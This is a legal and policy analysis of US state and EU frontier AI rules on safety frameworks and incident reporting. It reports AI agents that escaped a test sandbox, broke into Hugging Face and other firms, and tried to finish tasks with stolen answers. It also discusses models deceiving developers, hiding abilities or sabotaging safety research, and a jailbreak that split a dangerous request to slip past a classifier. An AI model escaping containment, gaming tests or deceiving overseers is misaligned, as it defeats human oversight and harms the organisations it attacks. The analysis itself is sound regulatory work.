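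A working group that Newsom convened after the veto offered an alternative in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its recommendations on the principle "trust but verify". Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Companies choose their methods and disclose them, officials learn which ones work, and legislators can write firmer rules later. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because he thinks AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. He credits mandatory transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments.

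The case for gathering evidence before legislating was stronger in 2024 than it is now, at least for cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, counts risks that were once hypothetical as documented concerns. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The report still recommends gathering evidence first, because rules written too early may entrench methods that don't work. But legislatures that take this approach should eventually act on the evidence they gather.

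Watching how a safeguard fails in ordinary use is a sensible way to improve it when a failure costs someone a few thousand dollars. It is much less sensible for biological weapons, where the first clear failure could kill more than 50 people. Near misses could provide evidence instead, but the state laws define a reportable incident by harm that has already happened, with one exception for models that deceive their developers. The company in the example would therefore not have had to report the episode of 9 March.

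The argument that the standards are vague is harder to dismiss. "Unreasonable risk" gives engineers no numerical target, and two juries might interpret it differently. But companies in many industries operate under a duty of reasonable care, which tends to become clearer as practices settle. The frameworks that SB 53 requires could help clarify it for AI developers, because they show what competitors do. For example, a developer that reviews its logs weekly when its rivals all filter in real time would have trouble defending its practice as reasonable.

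### How a promise becomes binding

The first prominent test of these rules came within six weeks of California's SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets risk levels and the safeguards for each. A few days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

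The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards against the model itself, for example if it acted deceptively, hid its abilities or sabotaged safety research. The group read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability. The complaint did not concern misuse by people, against which OpenAI had announced measures including monitoring and a trusted access programme for security professionals.

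OpenAI answered that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without human help. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, and was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release instead of calling the wording ambiguous.

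California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling or penalty is known to have followed, so the legal question remains open. In an enforcement case under the statute, the Attorney General would only need to show what the framework required and that OpenAI had not done it. They would not have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous or that anyone had been harmed.

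If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, an honest misunderstanding would probably not excuse OpenAI, but it might reduce the penalty. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements. The separate penalty for a company that fails to comply with its own framework has no such exception, though the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

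It is less clear how a court should read an ambiguous framework. Courts often interpret unclear contract terms against the party that wrote them, and doing the same here would give companies a reason to write precisely. But courts also hesitate to penalize a company for breaking a rule that nobody could have understood with confidence, and if the company wrote the rule, its account of what the rule meant carries some weight. Yet if companies may always choose the convenient meaning afterwards, the duty to comply will constrain them very little.

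The same mechanism applies to promises about misuse, and it suits some reactive safeguards rather well. An investigator can use dated records to check a promise like "We will patch any jailbreak that yields serious help with a biological weapon within 48 hours", but not one like "Our models robustly refuse dangerous requests". A developer that includes the first promise in its framework creates an enforceable duty to patch, which SB 53 itself doesn't contain, though it could also leave the promise out.

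### Putting the laws into practice

California's law has been in force for almost a year, but much of it still depends on decisions officials have not yet made. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list several, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how the state should sort incoming information about incidents. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which only the legislature can change.

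The Carnegie report says California's approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation disputes that such verification exists, and the text of SB 53 supports the critics more. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. The law protects employees who handle these risks when they report violations, and the Attorney General can sue. But SB 53 gives no official the right to test a model or inspect a developer's monitoring, rights that the EU's AI Office has. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

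The report also predicts that many governments will want confidence that models have had appropriate safety testing before allowing their deployment. SB 53 provides a little of that confidence through summaries written by the developer, but it doesn't let the state decide whether a model can be deployed. The report may still have some influence in Sacramento. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and other contributors now work for Anthropic and OpenAI, as the report discloses.

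New York may go further without new legislation. Its office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. Those requirements could show more clearly how companies rely on detection. The office probably could not reject a framework as too weak, because its express powers concern information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes passing confidential safety reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

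Illinois won't require large developers to have a framework until 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's text gives no separate starting date for the transparency report or the ban on misleading statements, so both appear to apply when the Act takes effect in January 2027. For that first year, large developers would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. Most will use the one they published for California.

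### Could federal law sweep these rules away?

Congress can override, or preempt, state law by statute. President Trump has pressed for a single national approach and, on 11 December 2025, signed an executive order against what he sees as excessive state regulation. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would have to persuade a court that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or persuade Congress to override it.

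The order did not deter Illinois. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill, dismissed Trump's threat, and the bill passed almost unanimously with Republican support, according to Fortune (2026). Its supporters also wanted federal action. Governor JB Pritzker argued at the signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Daniel Didech, the lead sponsor in the Illinois House, has called a federal approach the best way to regulate catastrophic risks, in an interview that the Center for American Entrepreneurship quotes with approval.

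In June, just after the Illinois legislature finished with its bill, Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reported that members of Congress had begun to debate a bipartisan frontier AI law. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI drew a mixed response from the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argued that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

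After the November elections, Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think a federal standard has become possible. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would still have to get past a president who prefers light regulation. A strict federal duty to prove safety before release therefore looks unlikely for now, as does a bill that abolishes the state laws without replacing them.

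A compromise that copied SB 53 into federal law and barred the states from going further is easier to imagine. Developers would need only one set of documents. But it would be a loss for critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, since it would end the Illinois audits, stop New York from adopting the minimum standards that Gounardes wants, and leave companies nationwide to judge their own safeguards.

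According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws already let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting, so developers would still have to meet the state requirements for the framework and the transparency report. Illinois would accept a federal regime in place of its whole Act, but only if that regime also required independent audits at least as strict as its own.

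## Which misuse must be reported, to whom and how fast?

A developer generally has to report misuse only once it has led to serious harm. In the EU a single death is enough, whereas the three state laws mostly set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No regime requires a report merely because a developer caught someone misusing its model and closed the account.

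### Serious incidents in the EU

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an event or fault involving an AI system is a serious incident if it results, "directly or indirectly", in any of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
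- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" brings misuse into the definition. When a fraudster uses a chat model to write to pensioners and one of them transfers her savings, the model contributes to the harm only through the fraudster's decision and then the victim's. It is hard to argue that a criminal's free choice breaks the chain of causation, because hardly any misuse would then qualify. But the Act doesn't specify how much the model has to contribute. A model that wrote the whole script clearly qualifies, but it is uncertain whether one that only corrected the spelling does.

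The Act also doesn't say how large a loss counts as serious harm to property. If the fraudster took €500 from each of 200 people, the total would be €100,000, and a developer could argue either that this is serious harm or that it isn't.

The definition also refers to AI *systems*, while Article 55 requires providers of *models* to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice closes most of this gap. Under Commitment 9, signatories ask whether their model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly, and must report even if they only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. The definition can still produce odd results. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 incident at OpenAI was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

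The Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not mention. These include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. Signatories could argue that a breach counts only if it also causes one of the four harms in the Act, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing interpretations. The AI Office could reply that the Code sets a separate deadline for breaches, which would have little purpose if signatories had to wait for some other harm. The AI Office's argument seems stronger in the case of signatories, because they chose to follow the Code, but only the Act's definition applies to non-signatories.

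Official guidance hasn't resolved these points. Article 73, which covers incidents with high-risk systems, required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2025. The European Commission (2025) published a draft that September. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft clarifies what makes an incident serious, and the final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version is known to have been published. The draft doesn't cover the duty in Article 55, so even a final version might help model providers only by analogy.

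For models, the Commission instead published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, with fields that match the information the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template is more useful to a company that has decided to report than to one still deciding whether it has to.

### Critical safety incidents in the three states

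The state laws build one definition on another. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, from development to deployment, will "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

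- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere and lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute.

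A *critical safety incident*, the event a developer has to report, is any of the following:

- harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk;
- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

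New York and Illinois use the same definitions. They also specify that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage, which matters because a cyberattack can reduce a company's market value by billions of dollars.

A developer must report even a single injury if it results from stolen weights or from the developer losing control of the model. But when a customer misuses a model, the developer usually has to report only harm from a catastrophic risk, to which the high threshold applies. Suppose a user gets expert help from a model with a pathogen, and its release kills or seriously injures 40 people. The developer would have to report the first death within ten days under the Code, but probably wouldn't have to report anything under the state laws.

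The statutes define a catastrophic risk by its outcome, and harm to 40 people is not that outcome. An official could object that the risk of mass death materialized when the user released the pathogen, whatever the final toll, which would be a sensible rule but doesn't match the statutory definition. A catastrophic risk must also be foreseeable, so a developer might even argue that it has no duty to report a disaster nobody could have predicted.

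### When the deadlines start

| Regime | Event | Deadline for first report | Runs from | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness that the model was involved | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| The Code | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
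| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same | Same |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Disruption of critical infrastructure; widespread infringement | 2 days | Awareness of the incident | National market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days | Same | Same |
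| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determination that it occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
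| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery of that risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |

Article 55 only requires providers to report "without undue delay". The fixed deadlines come from the Code, so a provider that hasn't signed it has none, though it would have trouble explaining why it took much longer than its competitors. Signatories may miss the deadlines only in exceptional circumstances.

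Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as the recruitment tool in the earlier example. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the article's deadlines. The 15 days can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so some of that time may pass before the provider hears about it. For medical devices, and for some systems whose providers already report under equivalent EU rules, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights infringements. Like Article 72, it will have little practical effect until the high-risk requirements start to apply in December 2027.

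Article 73 can also complicate a quick patch. The provider must investigate the incident, but if the investigation involves changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, it must inform the authorities before making the change. A company that wants to retrain a filter the same day should therefore notify the authority first and keep a copy of the old version. The Code has no such rule for models, although its root-cause analysis would be difficult to write without that copy.

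California's duty to report is already in force, and those in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. All three cover every frontier developer, including those too small to face the main penalties.

New York and Illinois set a much shorter reporting deadline than California and start counting earlier. Suppose a developer learns on a Monday morning that an attack has probably caused more than $1 billion in damage, and confirms this on Friday. In New York and Illinois, the report is due on Thursday morning, before the confirmation. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on Friday and has 15 days from then.

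The 24-hour rule applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk", so there must already be such an incident. Detection could do the most good when a developer's monitoring shows that a customer is days away from releasing a pathogen, but read literally, the rule doesn't apply then because nobody has been harmed yet. A court might interpret it more broadly, and any sensible company would call the police anyway.

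### What the report must explain

Under the Code, the first report must give the dates the incident began and ended, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and a description of the available material on the model's role. The signatory must also report what it has done or intends to do in response, and any action it recommends to the authorities.

Two further items can come later. One is a root-cause analysis, which describes the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that produced them, including the user's inputs and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". The other is any pattern from post-market monitoring that the signatory can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on near misses. These two items are the most useful for judging safeguards. A good root-cause analysis of the 9 March episode would show that the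 classifier scored each question separately, that the user had split a dangerous request into a dozen harmless-looking ones, and that the monitoring program took two days to flag the account.

The signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report with the root-cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. For example, a developer that learns on 1 June that its model was involved in a serious breach must report by 6 June and send updates by 4 July and 1 August. If it resolves the incident on 10 August, the final report is due by 9 October, more than four months after it learned of the breach.

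That is slow if other developers have the same weakness, though the updates must include the missing information as it becomes available. One reason to allow the delay is that a company that had to explain a jailbreak within five days would often guess. Companies may also hold back because they fear that reporting looks like admitting fault, so Samwald and colleagues include a recital that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission repeats this point for its template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

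The states require much less information. A developer gives the date, the reasons why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. On the California and New York reporting forms, the developer also states whether the incident was associated with its internal use of a model. No state requires a developer to explain which safeguards failed, how long detection took or what it has patched, so a one-paragraph report could comply fully and give officials almost no information about the developer's monitoring. A developer may amend its report when it learns more but doesn't have to.

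### The espionage campaign of 2025 under each regime

One case shows how far these rules diverge. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity involving its coding tool, Claude Code, and traced it to a group that it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used the tool against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities. It published its findings on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

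Most of the rules described here were not yet in force, and New York and Illinois had no such law. The discussion below treats the campaign as if all of them had applied.

On the published facts, the espionage campaign Anthropic reported may have been a serious incident under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, but a company could plausibly have denied that it was. Anthropic reported no deaths and no disruption of critical infrastructure. The intruders did take private data and login details, which could infringe EU data protection law, and that law protects a fundamental right. But Anthropic named neither the victims nor their countries, so it isn't clear whether EU law protected the people whose data was taken. Theft of trade secrets might also count as serious harm to property.

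Successful intrusions into government agencies and large companies look like a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories to the Code must report within five days. If Anthropic became aware of its model's involvement on 15 September, the report would have been due on 20 September, halfway through the ten-day investigation. If it first had to establish that some intrusions had succeeded, and did so only at the end of the investigation, the report would have been due on 30 September. The earlier date fits the Code's text better, because reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough and signatories may mark missing information as unknown. In that case, the AI Office would have had an initial report and, if the incident was unresolved, an update by 18 October, both before the incident became public.

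**Article 73** would not have applied, because a general coding tool is not a high-risk system. If the group had misused a high-risk system and the theft of personal data had counted as an infringement, the provider would have had up to 15 days to notify the national authority.

**California, New York and Illinois.** The campaign would have had to pass two tests and probably fails both. The first concerns human oversight. According to Anthropic, the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion, such as approving the move from exploring a network to attacking it and making the final decision on which data to take.

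An Attorney General could argue that the human oversight was not meaningful, citing Anthropic's own description of "minimal human oversight" or its example of an operator who spent two to ten minutes reviewing up to four hours of the model's work. But the statutes exclude conduct with any meaningful human "intervention", and someone who decides whether an attack goes ahead is supervising it in a fairly ordinary sense, even if only briefly.

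The second test is whether the damage exceeded $1 billion. If there were five successful intrusions and they counted as a single incident, they would have had to cause an average of more than $200 million in damage each. If each intrusion was a separate incident, at least one would have had to cause more than $1 billion in damage by itself. Anthropic published no estimate of the losses, and stolen information is hard to value.

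The campaign doesn't fit the other kinds of critical safety incident either. Nobody stole Claude's weights. The attackers did deceive Claude, but the statutes cover deception by a model against its developer. If the campaign had passed both tests and Anthropic had formed a reasonable belief about the damage on 25 September, its reports would have been due by 28 September in New York and Illinois, and by 10 October in California.

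The Code would therefore have required a report, within days, on what Anthropic called the first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. The state laws, including two that legislators completed after the case became public, probably would not have required one.

### A closed account and no known victim

Most cases a developer handles are less dramatic. Suppose its monitoring flags a customer who used the model to write 3,000 messages from a fake bank. The developer closes the account the next day without knowing whether the customer sent the messages or whether anyone paid.

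It would owe no report under any of these rules. Under the Code, a suspected link between the model and the harm is enough, but the harm itself must have occurred. New York and Illinois are broader on this point, because they require only a reasonable belief that the whole incident occurred, which could include inferring that people were hurt. That difference doesn't matter in a case like this because of the billion-dollar threshold.

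The developer's uncertainty is normal, because it sees only requests and answers, while the harm happens in someone else's bank account or network. Measure 9.1 of the Code therefore requires signatories to review sources beyond their own logs, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. If the police announce in June that a gang used this developer's model to rob pensioners, and the losses are serious, the 15 days start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. By then, the account may have been closed since March, and the developer may have deleted the conversations it needs for the root-cause analysis.

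Victims sometimes have to report too. Under EU law, a company that loses personal data usually has to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours. But the victim rarely knows which AI model the intruder used, or whether the intruder used one at all. The authority may therefore know about the harm and the developer about the misuse, without anyone connecting the two. In *AI Act* (2025), the notice that accompanied the draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission asked for examples of how the new duty interacts with other reporting regimes, which suggests it is aware of the overlap.

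The Code lets signatories combine several similar serious incidents in one report, but each must be serious in its own right, so small cases don't add up to a reportable one. A provider could close a thousand accounts that each cost somebody €300 and might never file a report, even though the losses total €300,000 and the account holders may all have used the same trick.

### Near misses

The AI Act doesn't mention near misses. The Code defines them very broadly, as situations in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Read literally, this might cover every dangerous request that a filter blocked, since some of those would have caused serious harm if the filter had failed.

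Signatories don't have to report a near miss as an incident, but they use the information to identify risks. A near miss can also be a reason to update the Model Report, as in the earlier example. Under Measure 1.3, a near miss that probably indicates an unacceptable risk is also a reason to review the company's whole Framework. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) compares this to a two-tier structure, with a high threshold for reporting and a much lower one for tracking.

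Information about near misses can still reach the AI Office in two ways. If a near miss leads a signatory to update its Model Report, the signatory must record how and why it changed the report and send the new version to the office. The office could learn of the 9 March episode this way only if the company concluded that the episode materially undermined the case for release. Hennis overlooks the second way, which is through the monitoring patterns in a serious incident report. If a model helped someone cause a death, its developer might then have to disclose that it had seen 40 similar attempts in the preceding months, which would be valuable information but too late to prevent that death.

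Companies can also report more than they have to. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running, and Hennis doubts that the event met the definition in Article 3(49). The Commission has not said which provision OpenAI filed the report under. One voluntary report doesn't establish a practice, especially since this event had already attracted attention and a company has less reason to report a jailbreak that nobody outside has noticed.

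The state laws require no reports of near misses, apart from the exception for models that deceive their developers.

### What the reports leave out

Because the thresholds depend on harm, the authorities mainly hear about cases in which safeguards failed and harm resulted. Suppose a developer closes 10,000 accounts in a year for attempted misuse. In 300 of these cases the user had already received substantial help, and in two of those 300 the developer learns of harm serious enough to meet the EU's definition. The AI Office receives two reports, and the states probably receive none. An official could learn from the two reports how detection can fail, but not how often it does. To judge the developer's detection, the official would need to know about all 300 cases and how long each of those accounts stayed open.

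Counting reports could even mislead. Every deadline in the table depends on what the developer, or sometimes its customer, knows or believes, so a company that monitors less carefully will have fewer deadlines to meet. If a rival monitors its users badly, it may never learn that its model contributed to harm. It would then file nothing and look safer than the developer that filed two reports.

The EU has some protection against this, since signatories must monitor their models and the Commission can demand further information, such as both companies' figures on closed accounts. State officials have no comparable power under these laws, though members of the public can also report incidents to them. The states will publish anonymised, aggregated information annually, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. But these summaries will cover critical safety incidents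 that the agencies have reviewed, so they could be nearly empty in a year with thousands of closed accounts. The individual reports are exempt from public records laws.

For now, the public learns about less harmful misuse mostly from what companies choose to publish. Anthropic released another misuse report in September 2026, which the malware catalogue Malpedia lists with labels for 37 groups. Such reports contain far more detail than any state requires, but the company selects the cases and the facts. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign gives the date of detection but omits the start date, which is the first item on the Code's list, so readers can't calculate how long the attackers worked unnoticed.

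Regulators have good reasons not to require a report on every closed account. Most reports would concern clumsy, failed attempts, and a small agency could easily miss the important case among thousands of trivial ones. Reports containing users' conversations would also raise privacy problems. These objections are much weaker against reporting totals, such as how many users received dangerous help before the developer closed their accounts and how long that took. None of the regimes routinely requires those figures.

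## What have authorities done when safeguards failed?

Authorities have mostly asked companies for information. The European Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke out of tests and attacked other organisations, and in early December 2026 it was reportedly preparing formal investigations. The US government had gone further in June by forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks. None of these actions has produced a ruling on whether a safeguard against misuse was adequate.

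### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreign countries and people, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes both episodes. The government aimed to keep American adversaries from using the two companies' technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

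That aim concerns misuse, but export controls address misuse by limiting who may receive a technology, not by testing a developer's safeguards. An official may want to deny a foreign intelligence service all access, even if the model's filters block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. The withdrawal is therefore not a finding that Anthropic's refusals, filters or monitoring had failed, and the models' return doesn't show that Anthropic had improved them. The company may have tightened its checks on customers, or officials may have decided that the danger was smaller than they had feared. The stated aim fits either explanation, and other developers would draw very different lessons from each.

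The episode shows that withdrawal is a practical remedy when the developer runs the model on its own servers. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days and then returned.

An executive order of the same month called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company may decline to give early access, but it now knows that the Commerce Department can force a model off the market after release.

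Access before release is better suited to testing preventive safeguards than reactive ones. In 30 days, officials could try thousands of jailbreaks against a filter, but they couldn't watch the developer catch real abusers. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose this information. A developer therefore can't tell whether a good record of closing accounts and patching weaknesses would count in its favour, whereas a signatory to the EU's Code can read what it has to justify.

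### Accidents in testing

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that agents built on two of its models had done this during an internal test of their hacking ability. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.

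These were accidents in testing, not misuse by customers. Nobody appears to have told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers had also switched off, for the test, the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its products, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The breach is therefore almost no evidence of how well those classifiers, or OpenAI's monitoring of accounts, would work against a malicious customer.

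The Hugging Face breach tests the rules on reporting and correction, which also apply to misuse. It also shows how hard it can be for a victim to trace an attack. The European Digital SME Alliance, a trade association, points out that Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. But when Hugging Face went public, it didn't know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A hospital attacked by a criminal with an AI agent would have much the same difficulty, and the criminal would have no reason to come forward as OpenAI did.

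### Did the AI Act require OpenAI to report the breach?

Officials quoted by Foo say both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to do so, which matters because another company might not report an incident unless required to.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable. According to the European Digital SME Alliance, OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in this case, because it was already available in Europe.

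Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep takes the opposite view. Küsters explains in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies to models that are on the market. Küsters treats the affected model as unreleased and the test as internal, and concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. This argument has some factual support, because OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

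However, "chiefly" leaves room for GPT-5.6 Sol to have played a part, and the Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could hardly rely on it for a model it was already selling. The case for a duty to report looks stronger if GPT-5.6 Sol contributed meaningfully to the breach, but Küsters has the better argument if it merely ran alongside the other model. The same question arises for Anthropic, and the answer depends on whether the Claude models involved were already on the market.

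Even then, the harm has to be serious enough to meet the Act's definition. Arnold and Llerena describe limited financial losses and no physical injury, so that is difficult to show. But OpenAI has also signed the Code, which requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The best argument that OpenAI had to report therefore rests on both the involvement of a released model and OpenAI's voluntary commitment to the Code. A company that hadn't signed could more easily deny that it owed a report for the same breach.

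The argument that the test lost its exemption when the agents reached a real company seems weak. Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but that exclusion is meant for trials that a provider deliberately runs outside the laboratory. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in a sealed environment.

A different legal theory may matter more in practice. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Article 55 gives this theory some support because it requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The theory would also spare the Commission from proving that a serious incident took place. The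 obvious objection is that Article 55 can't apply to the test if Article 2(8) excludes it from the Act altogether. The Commission would have a stronger case if a company later released the same model, because the company would then have to assess the model's risks in full and could hardly leave out its earlier escape.

Article 55 had applied to OpenAI since August 2025, but the Commission could fine it only from 2 August 2026, after both companies had disclosed their breaches. A company could argue that it can't be fined for what it did in July. The Commission would have an easier case if it found failings that continued into August, such as a test environment the company still hadn't secured.

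A court ruling on the research exemption would do little to clarify the law on misuse by customers. A model on sale in the EU is already on the market, so if a customer misuses it, the provider can't claim that it was still under development.

Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how providers should report serious incidents in tests before release, whether through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. He compares AI with aviation, where independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as ordinary ones. The comparison fits because developers run their most demanding tests before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the released version will have.

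### Why California's law probably didn't apply

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier AI laws in force in July. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach under that law's definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois will use the same definition from January 2027, so the analysis will matter there too.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm above a threshold that this breach did not reach. The fourth, deception by a model against its developer, requires no harm. But it sets three conditions, and a developer has to report only if all of them hold:

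- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which might qualify. They might also simply have used every available means of solving the task. Küsters, who draws on a presentation that OpenAI staff gave in August, writes that concealment wasn't the main problem, which weakens the case for deception.
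- The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability on set tasks, not to find out whether its agents would attack a real company. This condition is arguably met.
- The incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. Greater hacking skill raises the damage a model could do, but so do most improvements in capability, and a breach with limited losses is a long way from a catastrophe.

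The conditions are also somewhat circular. Officials would need a detailed account of what the agents did to decide whether OpenAI owed a report, but a report is meant to provide that account.

OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, mentions an official investigation by Alabama. Alabama isn't one of the three states with the laws described above, so its investigators would presumably have to rely on more general laws, such as those on computer crime or consumer protection.

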